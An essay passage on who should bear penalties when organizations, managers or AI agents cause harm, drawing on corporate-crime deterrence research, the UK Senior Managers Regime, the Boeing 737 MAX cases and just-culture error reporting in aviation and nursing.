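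The hospital can also undo a personal fine by reimbursing the manager. The penalty then becomes a small fine on the hospital, which affects the pace as little as the fine on the nurse does. But the hospital can't serve a prison sentence for the manager or restore a professional licence.

Lack of knowledge may be a bigger obstacle than any of these. The hospital responds to the fine in the table because it knows how much it can cut the risk by slowing the checks. A real hospital would probably have no such figures, and if it believed the pace made no difference, it would see no reason to slow down however large the fine. It could discover its mistake only by investigating, which a plain fine discourages. This makes the perverse effect more serious for a new technology like AI than for a familiar danger.

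The theory supports penalizing the organization for the conditions of work, the person who chose those conditions for choosing badly, and the operator only for failing to take care that was possible. It does not establish how large these effects are, and the hospital's results depend heavily on invented numbers. If slower checks cost $350,000 a year instead of $200,000, they would not be worth buying, and a fine that led the hospital to buy them would be a mistake by the model's own standard.

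### Who should pay when an AI agent causes harm?

AI agents carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, which makes it harder to decide who could have prevented a harm. The hospital might replace its triage tool with an agent that orders tests, discharges patients and books follow-up appointments, leaving the nurse to read a log afterwards.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) proposes dividing liability according to each party's ability to prevent harm and its resources to remedy it afterwards. The ability to prevent harm depends on who has information such as safety-test results, and who can change the agent's design or operation. The nurse would do poorly on both criteria, while the hospital would do well because it chooses which decisions to hand over to the agent. A large developer would also do well, since it can change the model.

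Kolt prefers these criteria to culpability because everyone involved could use the agent's autonomy as an excuse. The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, has a similar problem. It bases liability partly on control, so a business could reduce its liability by supervising its AI less. This resembles Arlen's perverse effect, except that the business avoids responsibility by giving up control instead of avoiding knowledge.

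Both the developer and the deployer can usually reduce the risk, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that any party left without liability will invest too little in safety. It objects that the human supervisor who approves the last step is currently exposed to liability while the designer of the faulty component is not. An article on Lawfare argues that the developer should bear the main responsibility because it is generally best placed to fix safety problems and can spread the cost through prices. That seems right for errors in the model, but a developer cannot give the hospital's nurses more time.

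In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh use an economic model to ask whether developers or operators should be liable when AI produces false statements. They find that the best choice may change as the technology develops, and that making operators liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the system. A plain fine can discourage monitoring, so the form of liability matters as much as who bears it.

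The law could stop businesses from avoiding knowledge of what their AI does by counting missing evidence against them. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes that poor or selectively kept logs should be evidence of a defective design, and could shift the burden of proof to the party best able to keep the records. If the hospital had kept no record of what its agent did, it would have to show that it was not at fault. It would then be better off monitoring the agent, and no one would have to calculate a detection rate.

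Legal scholars disagree about whether businesses should pay for AI harms even when nobody was careless, a rule known as strict liability. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, argues that under certain conditions this rule deters harm better than negligence does, and sketches a federal compensation scheme modelled on workers' compensation. Logue would keep existing rules for financial and legal AI. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, replies that strict liability could leave the people it is meant to protect worse off if it raises the cost of insuring against injury by more than the added safety is worth.

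A more radical proposal is to penalize the AI itself. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) think in *How to Count AIs* that penalties on humans will not be enough once agents make many decisions that no person reviews. They propose the "A-corp", a legal entity that identifiable humans own and AI agents run. It could hold money and computing power, make contracts and be sued. Agents need these resources to pursue their goals, so the threat of losing them should make the agents careful, whether or not they care about the law. The human owners could still be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

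Shavell's problem also applies to A-corps. An A-corp with $50,000 has no more to lose than the nurse, and a hospital could move its most dangerous work into one. Requiring every A-corp to hold minimum assets or insurance would limit the problem, but someone would have to set the minimum before anyone knew how much harm the agents could do.

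## What do enforcement records show about repeat offences?

Economic theory explains how a penalty could change an organization's behaviour, but its results depend on assumed numbers. Criminologists and accounting researchers have looked for actual effects in enforcement records of fraud, price-fixing, pollution and unsafe workplaces. Hardly any of these offences involved AI, but the records cover thousands of companies over several decades, and no comparable records exist yet for AI failures.

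### Laws, punishments and inspections

In *What Works?* (2016), Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues pooled 80 results from 58 studies of corporate crime. They sorted government measures into laws, punitive sanctions (such as fines, arrests and prosecutions), regulatory policy (such as inspections and the inspecting agency's resources), and combinations of these. Among measures used alone, only regulatory policy significantly reduced offending by companies, and the results varied with the type of study. Combinations consistently reduced offending by both individuals and companies.

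The effect sizes are in *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2014), by Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, an earlier and longer version of the review. The table gives its results for studies that compared companies or people at one point in time. Most are correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Two are standardized differences between those who faced the measure and those who did not. For both types of result, a positive number means less offending.

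| Measure | Offending by individuals | Offending by companies |
|---|---|---|
| Laws | Too few studies | Difference of 0.02 (5 studies), borderline |
| Punitive sanctions | Correlation of 0.03 (11 studies), not significant | Correlation of 0.08 (10 studies), not significant |
| Regulatory policy | Correlation of 0.10 (2 studies), significant | Correlation of −0.06 (18 studies), not significant; difference of 0.87 (8 studies), significant |
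| Several measures at once | Correlation of 0.10 (5 studies), significant | Correlation of 0.11 (6 studies), significant |

Even the consistent effects are small. A correlation of 0.11 accounts for little more than 1% of the variation in offending between companies. The studies with the weakest designs were the most likely to find that a measure worked, so the true effects may be even smaller.

The two results for regulatory policy and companies contradict each other. Simpson and colleagues speculate that too much regulation may provoke companies into defiance. A more mundane explanation is that agencies inspect bad companies more often and find more violations when they do. Either of these would produce a negative correlation even if every inspection made the company safer.

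CrimeSolutions, a US government guide to what works in criminal justice, rates these strategies "Ineffective" in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*. That rating is stronger than the evidence supports. It is based on the company results for laws, punitive sanctions and the 18 correlational studies of regulation, and leaves out the eight studies that found a large effect of regulation and the six on combined measures. It would be fairer to say that researchers have not shown that punishment alone works.

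The average also combines results for very different offences. "Corporate crime" in these studies can mean a price-fixing conspiracy or a missing safety sign, and there's little reason to expect one remedy to work equally well on both. Several of the reviewers later made this criticism themselves in *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity* (Rorie, Alper and colleagues, 2018), which used their own data to argue that pooling studies is problematic in a field that defines its subject so loosely. The criminologist John Braithwaite, whose theory of responsive regulation has regulators start with persuasion and escalate to punishment, welcomed the review in *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016) but thought the available studies had limits for most of its tests.

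The review cannot show whether punishing a manager works better than punishing the manager's employer, because its table groups studies by whose offending the researchers measured, not by who was penalized. For example, a survey that asked managers whether they would break a rule if their company faced a fine could count as a study of individuals.

Schell-Busey and colleagues recommend regular inspections with a cooperative or educational element, backed by other measures, which offers some support for acting before anyone is hurt. An inspector who visited the hospital could notice that nurses had one minute per check and require a slower pace, whereas a prosecutor would usually hear of the pace only after a death.

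### How many companies offend again?

The best recent summary of repeat offending is by Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers*. They reviewed 33 studies that each covered at least five years, 27 of which followed the same companies throughout. Past violations generally predicted later ones, and a minority of companies accounted for a large share of the total:

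- **Dutch companies that handle dangerous substances:** of 567 companies between 2007 and 2021, 11% had 40 or more violations each and together committed a third of all those detected.
- **British environmental offenders:** 528 companies out of 2,952, or 18%, committed half of the 4,866 violations between 2000 and 2016.
- **Australian corporate groups:** a third of the offending groups committed 76% of the offences, mostly through subsidiaries.

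A company can appear in these lists because it is badly run or simply because it is large. In one American study in the review, companies with more facilities had more violations in total but fewer per facility. Suppose a hospital chain runs the same triage tool at 20 sites, each with a 20% yearly risk of a fatal miss. It should expect four such deaths a year, while a single hospital with identical working conditions should expect one every five years. The chain would look like a chronic offender even though its sites are no more dangerous than the single hospital.

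The figures for large American criminal cases have the same weakness. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen found in *During Biden's Final Year, Prosecutions of Corporate Criminals Fell* that 15% of the Justice Department's deferred and non-prosecution agreements with large corporations involved repeat offenders. That is consistent with the October 2021 estimate by Lisa Monaco, then Deputy Attorney General, that 10% to 20% of significant corporate settlements involved companies that had settled before.

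The 15% share does not measure how likely a sanctioned company is to offend again. Estimating that would require following every company after its first settlement and counting how many were sanctioned again within a stated number of years. The share also doesn't show whether the second offence resembled the first. A bank that rigged currency prices and later helped customers evade sanctions counts as a repeat offender, but this would be a repeat failure as defined here only if the same weakness in the bank led to both offences.

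Official definitions can hide repeat offenders too. Bloomberg Government's *Close the Sentencing Guideline Gap for Corporate Convictions* points out that under the federal Sentencing Guidelines, a company's earlier convictions increase its recommended fine but its earlier settlements without conviction do not. A company can therefore settle several criminal cases and still have a clean record when a court calculates its fine. Prosecutors, however, can count earlier settlements when they decide whether to charge.

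### Do settlements or convictions work better?

Public Citizen's *Soft on Corporate Crime* argues that settlements do not work and that prosecutors should seek convictions instead, on the grounds that most corporations that avoided prosecution despite several criminal cases did so more than once. But if prosecutors settle most cases with large companies, most repeat offenders will have settled, however well settlements work.

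Shirley (2023), in *Crime and Punishment*, compares publicly traded US companies that resolved federal criminal cases between 2003 and 2018 by pleading guilty with those that used deferred or non-prosecution agreements. The study looks at how misconduct in each group changed after their cases, which allows for the possibility that one group was worse to begin with.

The results depend on the kind of misconduct. Companies that settled without a conviction were less likely to face another federal prosecution or action by the Securities and Exchange Commission over their accounts, but they were more likely to break federal, state or local regulations. Among companies whose original crime was financial, those that pleaded guilty were more likely to have weak internal financial controls afterwards.

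One explanation is that settlements require companies to change, and guilty pleas often do not. A settlement may require a company to appoint a compliance director, change its board or accept an outside monitor, whereas prosecutors usually end their involvement after a guilty plea. But this does not explain the rise in regulatory violations well, unless companies improve only what prosecutors are watching.

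Fear of conviction may also be a weaker deterrent than is commonly assumed. Shirley cites a 2013 study by Markoff, which found that no publicly traded company convicted between 2001 and 2010 went out of business because of the conviction. Arthur Andersen's collapse therefore looks like an exception.

Shirley studied corporate prosecutions whether or not prosecutors also charged the people involved. The study therefore compares the effects of different corporate penalties, and cannot distinguish companies whose staff went to prison from those whose staff kept their jobs.

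### What happens when the monitor leaves

Monitors come closest to what accident researchers recommend, because they examine how a company works as well as what it did wrong. In *Out of Site, Out of Mind?*, Gallo, Lynch and Tomy (2023) studied companies with deferred or non-prosecution agreements. Having a monitor was associated with 18% to 25% fewer violations while the monitor was on site, but the reduction did not last after the monitor left.

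If a monitor had the same effect at the hospital, the yearly risk of a fatal miss would fall from 20% to about 15% or 16%, then return to 20%. Moving to four minutes per check would cut it to 5% for as long as the hospital kept the slower pace. The comparison is only illustrative, since Gallo and colleagues counted legal violations, not deaths. A monitor might lead staff to take more care because someone is watching, or might get the company to make a lasting change. The fading effect suggests that the monitors mostly did the first.

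Time may also be a factor, since monitors usually stay for two or three years and a company's habits may take longer to change. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Independent Monitorships, Corporate Culture, and the Limits of Compliance Reform* (2026) likewise says that doubts persist about whether monitors can produce lasting change. Whatever the reason, the finding weakens the case for monitors as a cure. But when the Fraud Section settled a dozen cases in 2025 without appointing any monitors, it gave up a measure that does seem to reduce violations for a while.

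### Penalties on individuals

Much less evidence exists on personal penalties. A 1997 study by Simpson and Koper, included in Kluin and colleagues' review, found that companies that changed their chief executive had a lower risk of offending afterwards. According to Shirley, a 2019 study by Garrett and colleagues found that chief executives were more likely to leave in the year of a prosecution, but found no sign that those who stayed took pay cuts.

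This is some support for holding individuals responsible when they have the power to change how an organization runs. Unlike a new nurse, a new chief executive can change budgets, targets and the people who set them. Even for chief executives, the link may not be causal, because a board that replaces its leader after a scandal may be making other changes at the same time.

There is even less research on ordinary staff. *There Is No Quick Fix*, a 2025 study based on interviews with company compliance officers, notes that most work on punishment in organizations concerns outside penalties, such as fines and prison, and that research on companies' own discipline is rather limited. Eighteen of the officers thought that sanctions such as warnings and dismissal could sometimes change behaviour. All of them wanted the option, but none thought it was a suitable first step. These are the officers'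 opinions, and the study did not measure what happened after a dismissal.

### The UK's Senior Managers Regime

The largest experiment in personal responsibility is in British finance. In 2013 a parliamentary commission on the banking crisis concluded that top bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions, another case of the problem of many hands. The government responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in March 2016, extended to insurers in December 2018 and reached most other financial firms a year later. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, run the regime.

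Every senior manager needs a regulator's approval before starting and must have a written statement of what they are responsible for. Larger firms also keep a map showing who is responsible for each part of the business, so that no part is left unassigned. If a firm breaks the rules, the regulators can penalize the manager responsible for that area, but they must prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. The original 2013 law would have required the manager to prove that they did take such steps, but Parliament removed that provision before it took effect.

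The regime resembles Thompson's proposal to name the responsible people in advance, and like the American responsible-officer doctrine it ties responsibility to authority.

In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform, and many people could not use their accounts properly for weeks. The bank did not return to normal until December. In 2022 regulators fined TSB £48.65 million. In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 for not making sure that the company supplying the platform was ready. It was the PRA's first penalty for breaking the conduct rules for senior managers, seven years after they came into force.

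Abarca's position was like that of a hospital executive who accepts a developer's assurances about its triage tool. The regulators penalized both the organization and Abarca, whose job was to check, but not the staff who struggled with the platform. His fine came five years after the failure, and nobody can tell whether it made other information officers more careful.

Such cases are rare. In its first decade the regime produced only a handful of public penalties against senior managers, although it covers tens of thousands of firms. The best-known earlier case was in 2018, when the regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. Supporters can argue that few cases are necessary because managers behave better when they know their names are on the responsibilities map, but critics can argue from the same low number that managers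 have little to fear.

Official evaluations have not settled the question either. When the PRA reviewed the regime in 2020, about 95% of the firms it surveyed said the regime had improved individuals' behaviour. That suggests the rules made people think about their duties, but the firms were describing their own conduct to their regulator. The review did not compare rates of misconduct.

The staggered start would have allowed such a comparison. Between March 2016 and December 2018 the full regime applied to banks but not to insurers, so a researcher could check whether misconduct fell faster at banks. The comparison would be imperfect, because insurers had a lighter version of the rules and the two industries have different scandals, but it would be better than asking firms what they think.

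The government and regulators are now cutting the regime back. They consulted on changes in 2025 and published the results in April 2026. The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) reports a widespread wish to streamline the regime without undermining its benefits. According to the law firm HFW's briefing, *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026), the government and regulators aim to halve the regulatory burden while keeping individuals firmly accountable.

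Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SMCR Phase 1 reforms* (2026) reports that most of the first changes took effect on April 24, 2026. The changes listed in the FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026) cover criminal record checks, the rules on temporary cover for an absent manager, and the statements and maps of responsibilities. Deeper changes need legislation. The government also wants regulators to decide on applications within two months instead of three, according to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026).

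The FCA was already deciding 94.7% of applications within two months (FCA, 2026). Regulators have no similarly precise measure of how much misconduct the regime prevents, so they will find it hard to tell whether a version with half the burden works as well.

### Boeing and its pilot

Prosecutors rarely pursue both a person and a company for the same deception and leave a record long enough to show what happened to each. They did so after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019.

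Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft in March 2019. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let it fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed the flight-control software so that one faulty sensor could no longer activate it. Airlines also had to train their pilots for the aircraft in a simulator. These changes came before prosecutors had charged anyone, so the redesign was not a result of either criminal case.

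In January 2021 Boeing admitted the deception and agreed to pay $2.5 billion under a deferred prosecution agreement. Of this, $1.77 billion was compensation for airlines and $500 million was for the victims' families. The criminal fine was $243.6 million, the amount prosecutors calculated Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training. In the economists' model, a fine equal to the gain is too small unless every offence is detected. Boeing also lost many billions of dollars while its aircraft were grounded. Prosecutors did not appoint an independent monitor.

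Prosecutors charged Mark Forkner in October 2021. They said he had discovered in 2016 that Boeing's software could act at much lower speeds than the FAA believed, and had kept this from the agency so that airlines could avoid expensive training. His lawyers said that Boeing's engineers had changed the software without telling him. In March 2022 a jury acquitted him after deliberating for less than two hours.

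The defence described a common arrangement in which one employee dealt with the FAA and other people changed the software. In prosecuting one employee, prosecutors had to show what that employee knew and intended. They could not use the case to examine why the company had no reliable way of getting the engineers' change into the documents it gave the FAA.

Boeing's agreement was due to end on January 7, 2024. Two days earlier, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers at the factory had not refitted the bolts that held it. Nobody died. In May 2024 the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to build and enforce a compliance programme to prevent and detect fraud throughout its operations. Boeing disagreed, and no court ruled on the alleged breach.

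In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty and accept an independent monitor. Judge Reed O'Connor, who had also presided over Forkner's trial, rejected the deal that December, partly because it gave the court too small a role in choosing and supervising the monitor. In May 2025, under a new administration, the Justice Department instead offered a non-prosecution agreement and asked O'Connor to dismiss the charge.

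Judge O'Connor dismissed the criminal case against Boeing on November 6, 2025, although he agreed with the families' lawyers that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", FlightGlobal reports. Boeing agreed to pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures. It could also choose its own compliance consultant, whereas the rejected plea deal had required an independent monitor, according to Fortune (2025).

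On March 31, 2026, a federal appeals court ruled unanimously that the Justice Department had not violated the families' rights as crime victims (Fifth Circuit, 2026). The department's agreement with Boeing therefore stays in force, and Boeing will avoid prosecution as long as it complies, according to ch-aviation. In April the families asked all the judges of the court to review the decision, arguing that it lets corporate defendants game the courts, as Chiem (2026) reports in *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*.

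Boeing has reached two criminal settlements over the same deception, but neither the company nor any individual has been convicted of it. The clearest admission of responsibility came in a civil case in August 2026, when a Boeing lawyer accepted full responsibility for the Ethiopian crash in front of a Chicago jury, according to *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (Finn, 2026). The jury awarded $29 million to the family of Mick Ryan, a United Nations employee (AFP, 2026, *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family*).

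Whether the panel blowout was a repeat failure depends on how broadly the first failure is described. The first involved misleading a regulator about software, and the second involved forgetting four bolts. In both cases, though, one group of employees made a change and Boeing's records did not inform the people who needed to know. The software change never reached the FAA's documents, and the factory had no record that workers had opened the panel. Shareholders made a broader complaint, accusing Boeing of putting profit before safety and overstating its commitment to safe aircraft. An appeals court ruled in July 2026 that they could not sue as a single class, according to Reuters' *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout* (2026).

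Under the broader description, Boeing repeated the offence within three years despite the fine, the compensation, the promises and the trial of an employee. The original fault itself has not recurred, most likely because regulators grounded the aircraft until Boeing fixed it.

### Why these records can mislead

Enforcement records include only the offences that someone detects. Suppose a chain of clinics breaks a safety rule ten times a year and inspectors catch two of the violations. After a large fine, the chain cuts its violations to five, but inspectors now visit more often and catch three. Recorded violations rise by 50% even though actual violations have halved. Kluin and colleagues describe how, in practice, inspectors who find a serious violation go back to check whether the company has fixed it, and may find others on the second visit.

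Sanctioned companies are also not a random sample. Gallo and colleagues found that prosecutors were more likely to appoint monitors after severe offences, and less likely if the company had reported itself or had more independent directors. So a company with a monitor may do worse afterwards because it was worse to start with.

It is just as easy to make the opposite error and credit a fine with an improvement that was due to luck. Authorities usually step in after an unusually bad year, and the next year tends to be better whatever they do. Luck also made replacing only the nurse look effective at the hospitals that then went three years without a death.

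Finally, companies face penalties in combination. Between the first crash and the blowout, Boeing faced a grounding, a criminal settlement, lawsuits, the trial of a former employee and the dismissal of its chief executive. No statistical method can separate their effects at a single company. Likewise, the finding that combined measures work best does not show which of the measures mattered.

The fall in violations while a monitor is present is fairly convincing, because closer scrutiny should have uncovered more violations. It would be less convincing if regulators leave monitored companies alone because they assume someone else is watching. A 2021 study by Nguyen that Shirley describes has a stronger design. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the FBI shifted its attention to terrorism, for reasons unrelated to how companies were behaving, and white-collar crime rose significantly.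 That is good evidence that the chance of getting caught matters, as economic theory predicts.

The claim that a few companies commit most offences is only partly supported, because differences in company size and repeat inspections make offences look more concentrated than they are. The evidence is too weak to show that punishment alone deters companies or that settlements fail. Nobody has shown that the UK regime improved behaviour, though it may well have.

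None of these studies compares companies whose only penalty was losing an employee with companies that paid only a fine for the same kind of offence. Garrett's data on federal settlements could be a starting point, since prosecutors charged individuals in only some of those cases. A researcher could follow companies with and without individual charges for ten years and count later violations of the same kind. Prosecutors probably charge individuals when the evidence against them is strongest, so the two groups would differ from the start, but the comparison would still test the question directly.

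## Does blame make staff hide errors?

Organizations and regulators often learn of a mistake only if the person who made it reports it. Suppose a nurse at the hospital approves the triage tool's advice to send a patient home, realizes ten minutes later that a blood test pointed to a heart attack, and calls the patient back in time. Only the nurse knows how close the patient came to dying. If the nurse reports it, the hospital learns that the tool misreads this blood test and that one minute is too short to notice the error. Otherwise, the hospital may not find out until someone dies.

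A nurse who reports an error has little to gain, because the nurse risks a reprimand and the benefit goes to future patients. Staff who expect punishment are therefore likely to report less. A hospital may have financial reasons not to look for errors, but even one that wants to find them depends on reports from staff who have reason to keep quiet.

Safety researchers' usual remedy is a just culture, in which organizations don't punish honest mistakes but do punish recklessness and deliberate harm. One of these researchers, James Reason, preferred it to a "no-blame" policy, which had no way to deal with people who knowingly and repeatedly take dangerous risks. In the foreword to GAIN Working Group E's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide for aviation organizations, Reason estimates that organizations using this approach judge only about 10% of the unsafe acts behind bad events to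 be culpable.

Fear of punishment may also prevent some errors. The guide cites the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, which holds that the threat of conviction gives people an extra motive to take care. It also cites the reply of two legal scholars, Robinson and Grall, that people who are merely negligent haven't noticed the risk and so can't be deterred. The reply seems too strong, because a threat might make a nurse refuse to work at a dangerous pace even if it cannot make the nurse notice a blood test. Whether blame does more good than harm depends on how many errors fear prevents and how many it hides, and researchers have mostly measured the hiding.

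### Better wards, more recorded errors

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson compared medication errors in eight hospital units. Detected error rates were higher where nurses rated their manager and their unit more highly, although she had expected fewer errors in units with better leadership and working relationships. Her explanation was that a detected error rate depends both on how many errors people make and on how willing they are to report them.

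Management style differed greatly between the units. According to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, a nurse who had made a mistake in one of the stricter units compared the experience to being a naughty two-year-old. Managers in the more open units often wore scrubs and discussed their own mistakes with staff.

Recorded errors can make a safer ward look worse. Suppose one ward makes 100 errors a year and reports 10% of them, while another makes 40 and reports half. The first ward records 10 errors and the second records 20, so an executive who disciplines the ward with more recorded errors would punish the safer one. Staff there would then have good reason to report only 10% of their errors too.

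Eight units are a small sample, and Edmondson could not count undetected errors. Staff hiding errors out of fear could explain her result, but the better-rated units might also have had sicker patients who needed more drugs. Changes in the law provide a better test because they let researchers compare the same people before and after.

### Air traffic control in Denmark and the Netherlands

In 1997 a freedom-of-information law required Denmark's aviation authority to release the contents of pilots' and controllers' incident reports. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by an official at the authority. Parliament then passed a law, in force from August 2001, that made reporting compulsory, made it illegal for the authorities to disclose reports, and protected people from prosecution based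 on what they reported.

In the best-known result, Danish air traffic controllers filed 980 reports in the law's first year, up from 15 the year before, but most were about kinds of event they had not previously reported. In GAIN Working Group E's like-for-like comparison, reports of losses of separation, where two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, rose from 15 to between 40 and 50, roughly tripling. Pilots' reports rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). The law changed three things at once, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from the protection against punishment and how much from the new duty to report.

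More reports do not prove that flying became safer, and could even mean that people had become less careful. The closest thing to evidence on safety is Christensen's count of runway incursions by private aircraft, meaning cases where an aircraft entered a runway when it should not have. After reports revealed the problem, the authority began a campaign against it in autumn 2002. The count rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 31, 18 and 9. Total reports averaged about 3,700 a year, so pilots had probably not just stopped reporting. But the numbers are small, and the problem was mostly at one airport.

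In 1998 a Delta Air Lines jet at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport had to abandon its take-off because a Boeing 747 was being towed across the runway. Prosecutors charged the controllers involved, and the courts found them at fault but imposed no punishment. Moxon, an aviation journalist, writes that controllers then filed half as many incident reports. According to the Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *Report on the Aviation Symposium* (2024), the controllers' employer, the air traffic control organization LVNL, was angry and thought prosecutors should have charged it instead of its staff.

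FlightGlobal quotes a European aviation official who had not seen a similar drop elsewhere in Europe. That makes an industry-wide cause less likely, though many countries had only just started collecting reports. The controllers received no sentence, which suggests that a light sentence does not prevent the damage. The main weakness is that the figure comes from LVNL, which wanted legal protection for its staff. In 2024 LVNL described the case as still one of the few in which an air traffic organization had measured how a prosecution affected reporting.

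Dutch prosecutors have since agreed not to charge people for unintentional violations that the prosecutors know about only from a compulsory report, unless there was gross negligence. LVNL says the agreement has produced an excellent reporting culture and that prosecutors have brought no civil aviation cases for more than ten years. Belgium's air traffic control company, skeyes, recorded 2,029 reports in 2025, 20 times as many as 15 years earlier, and attributes the increase to its own just culture.

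Health care has more studies of just culture but weaker evidence. The 2025 review *Adverse event reporting and patient safety* concludes that just culture provides a sound framework for raising reporting rates, but also calls for standard ways to measure whether such programmes work. Many studies measure what staff say they would do rather than what they did. For example, Dwidar, Fakhry and Abdel-Hamed (2025) surveyed 163 nurse interns in Egypt about their willingness to report near misses. Respondents may overstate their honesty, particularly since nurses and other clinicians underreport incidents worldwide, according to the review *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*.

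### RaDonda Vaught and Vanderbilt

In December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, went to get the sedative Versed for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient. She typed "VE" into the hospital's computerized dispensing cabinet, which found no match because it listed Versed under its generic name, midazolam. She used an override that unlocked many more drugs and typed "VE" again. This time the cabinet showed vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. She injected it, and Murphey died.

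Vaught reported her mistake at once. Vanderbilt, however, failed to notify state and federal regulators, as the law required, and told the medical examiner that Murphey had died of natural causes, according to KFF Health News' *In Nurse's Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears 'Heavy' Responsibility for Patient Death*. The hospital fired Vaught and reached a settlement that barred Murphey's family from discussing the death in public. An anonymous tip alerted regulators in October 2018. A timeline from UTCLE shows that the state decided that month not to discipline Vaught. Federal inspectors then made a surprise visit to the hospital, which submitted a plan in November to correct the problems they had found.

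In early 2019 prosecutors charged Vaught with reckless homicide. The state health department reversed its decision and later revoked her licence. In March 2022 a jury convicted her of negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. The judge sentenced her to three years' probation, and the court will erase the conviction if she completes it, according to KFF Health News' *No Prison Time for Tennessee Nurse Convicted of Fatal Drug Error*. An appeals court later refused to restore her licence, Becker's Hospital Review reports.

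Vanderbilt received no punishment. A state investigator testified that the health department thought the hospital bore a "heavy burden of responsibility", but a lawyer had advised the department that it could discipline only gross negligence. The investigator also thought that the death certificate was inaccurate, but did not look into this as a possible crime.

The hospital's conditions resemble the ones behind the Tempe crash. ISMP's *Criminalization of Human Error and a Guilty Verdict* (2022), by an institute that collects reports of medication errors, lists some of them:

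- The cabinet released a paralysing drug after a nurse had typed two letters.
- Staff could not search by brand name and generic name at the same time.
- The department where Murphey was waiting had no barcode scanner to check drugs against the patient's orders.

Nurses had used overrides to get Murphey almost two dozen drugs in the days before she died. ISMP had also received reports of very similar errors at other hospitals, and had recommended safer storage for the drugs involved a year earlier.

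The case casts doubt on the idea that frightened staff are the main obstacle to learning. The nurse reported her error, as safety researchers want staff to do, and her employer concealed it. The correction plan came before the criminal charges, so the tip and the inspection probably did more than the prosecution to make Vanderbilt safer. Other hospitals could learn from the death once it was public. *A failure in the medication delivery system* (2022) describes how Henry Ford Health used the details to improve its own safeguards.

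Two years after Vaught's error, another nurse made a similar one, according to KHN. The nurse searched for Versed through an override using only the first few letters and took out a different drug, verapamil. That patient survived. In 2020 one cabinet manufacturer let hospitals require five letters, so that a nurse typing "VERSE" can't get vecuronium, however tired they are. Another manufacturer later made five letters standard.

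### Did nurses stop reporting?

The American Nurses Association predicted that the conviction would discourage nurses from reporting errors. In *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe* (2024), Dekeseredy, Haggerty and Sedney interviewed eight nurses at one teaching hospital in the months after the verdict. All eight thought the publicity might affect how promptly nurses reported errors. Some said managers had disciplined or threatened them over small mistakes that nobody would have noticed if they had kept quiet. Some had become more defensive, for example by refusing doctors' spoken orders and waiting for written ones, even if this delayed treatment.

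But two large hospital groups, Hackensack Meridian Health and Cleveland Clinic, told Becker's Hospital Review that staff had reported more errors in the year after the conviction. Hackensack had linked its reporting form to patients' electronic records and rewarded staff who reported near misses, and staff had more time because there were fewer COVID-19 patients. These changes might have outweighed the fear, or the fear might have had little effect on what nurses did. The groups were also describing their own success to a trade publication, and hospitals where reports fell had less reason to say so.

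Nobody seems to have published a count of error reports across many hospitals before and after the verdict. Such a count might not show a clear change, because nurses already feared individual blame for systemic errors before the verdict (Paradiso, 2022, *Rebuilding trust in just culture*). The prediction remains plausible but unproven for American nurses.

### Judging one person's fault

A just culture depends on separating honest mistakes from culpable ones. Reason's 1997 procedure for doing this asks a series of questions about each unsafe act, as GAIN Working Group E explains:

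1. **Intent.** Did the person mean to do it, and mean to cause the harm? If so, it is sabotage or something like it, and a matter for the police.
2. **Impairment.** Was the person under the influence of alcohol or drugs? Prescribed medicine counts less heavily than recreational drugs.
3. **Known rules.** Did the person knowingly break a safety rule? If so, was the rule available, understandable, correct and workable? Breaking a workable rule may be reckless. If the rule was unworkable, the organization caused the violation.
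4. **Substitution test.** Could a well-motivated colleague with similar skills and experience have made the same error in the same circumstances? If not, was the person badly trained or unsuited to the job? If neither explanation applies, the person may have been negligent.
5. **Past pattern.** Does the person have a history of unsafe acts? If so, they may need training or counselling even if this error was blameless.

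At the hospital, nobody wanted the patient to die, and suppose that nobody was drunk. The remaining questions give different answers for each person.

| | Knowingly broke a workable rule? | Could a good colleague have done the same? | Past pattern to check | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | No, if one minute was too short to follow the rules on reading records | Yes | Many more misses than colleagues at the same pace | Blameless |
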